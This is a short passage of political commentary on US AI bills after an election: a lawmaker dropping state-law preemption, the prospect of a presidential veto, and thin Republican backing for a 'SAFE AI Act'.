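The election probably influenced these bills more than it influenced the June order, which came too early. Trahan dropped most of her bill's preemption of state laws 16 days after the vote. She may have been responding to voters' anger at the AI industry, but she also had the simpler reason that her party was about to control the House and would no longer need to offer Republicans as much to pass a bill there.

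Passing a law is harder, because Trump can still veto it. Although 64 percent of Republican voters had supported a formal review in June, the SAFE AI Act had one Republican backer in Congress by early December.
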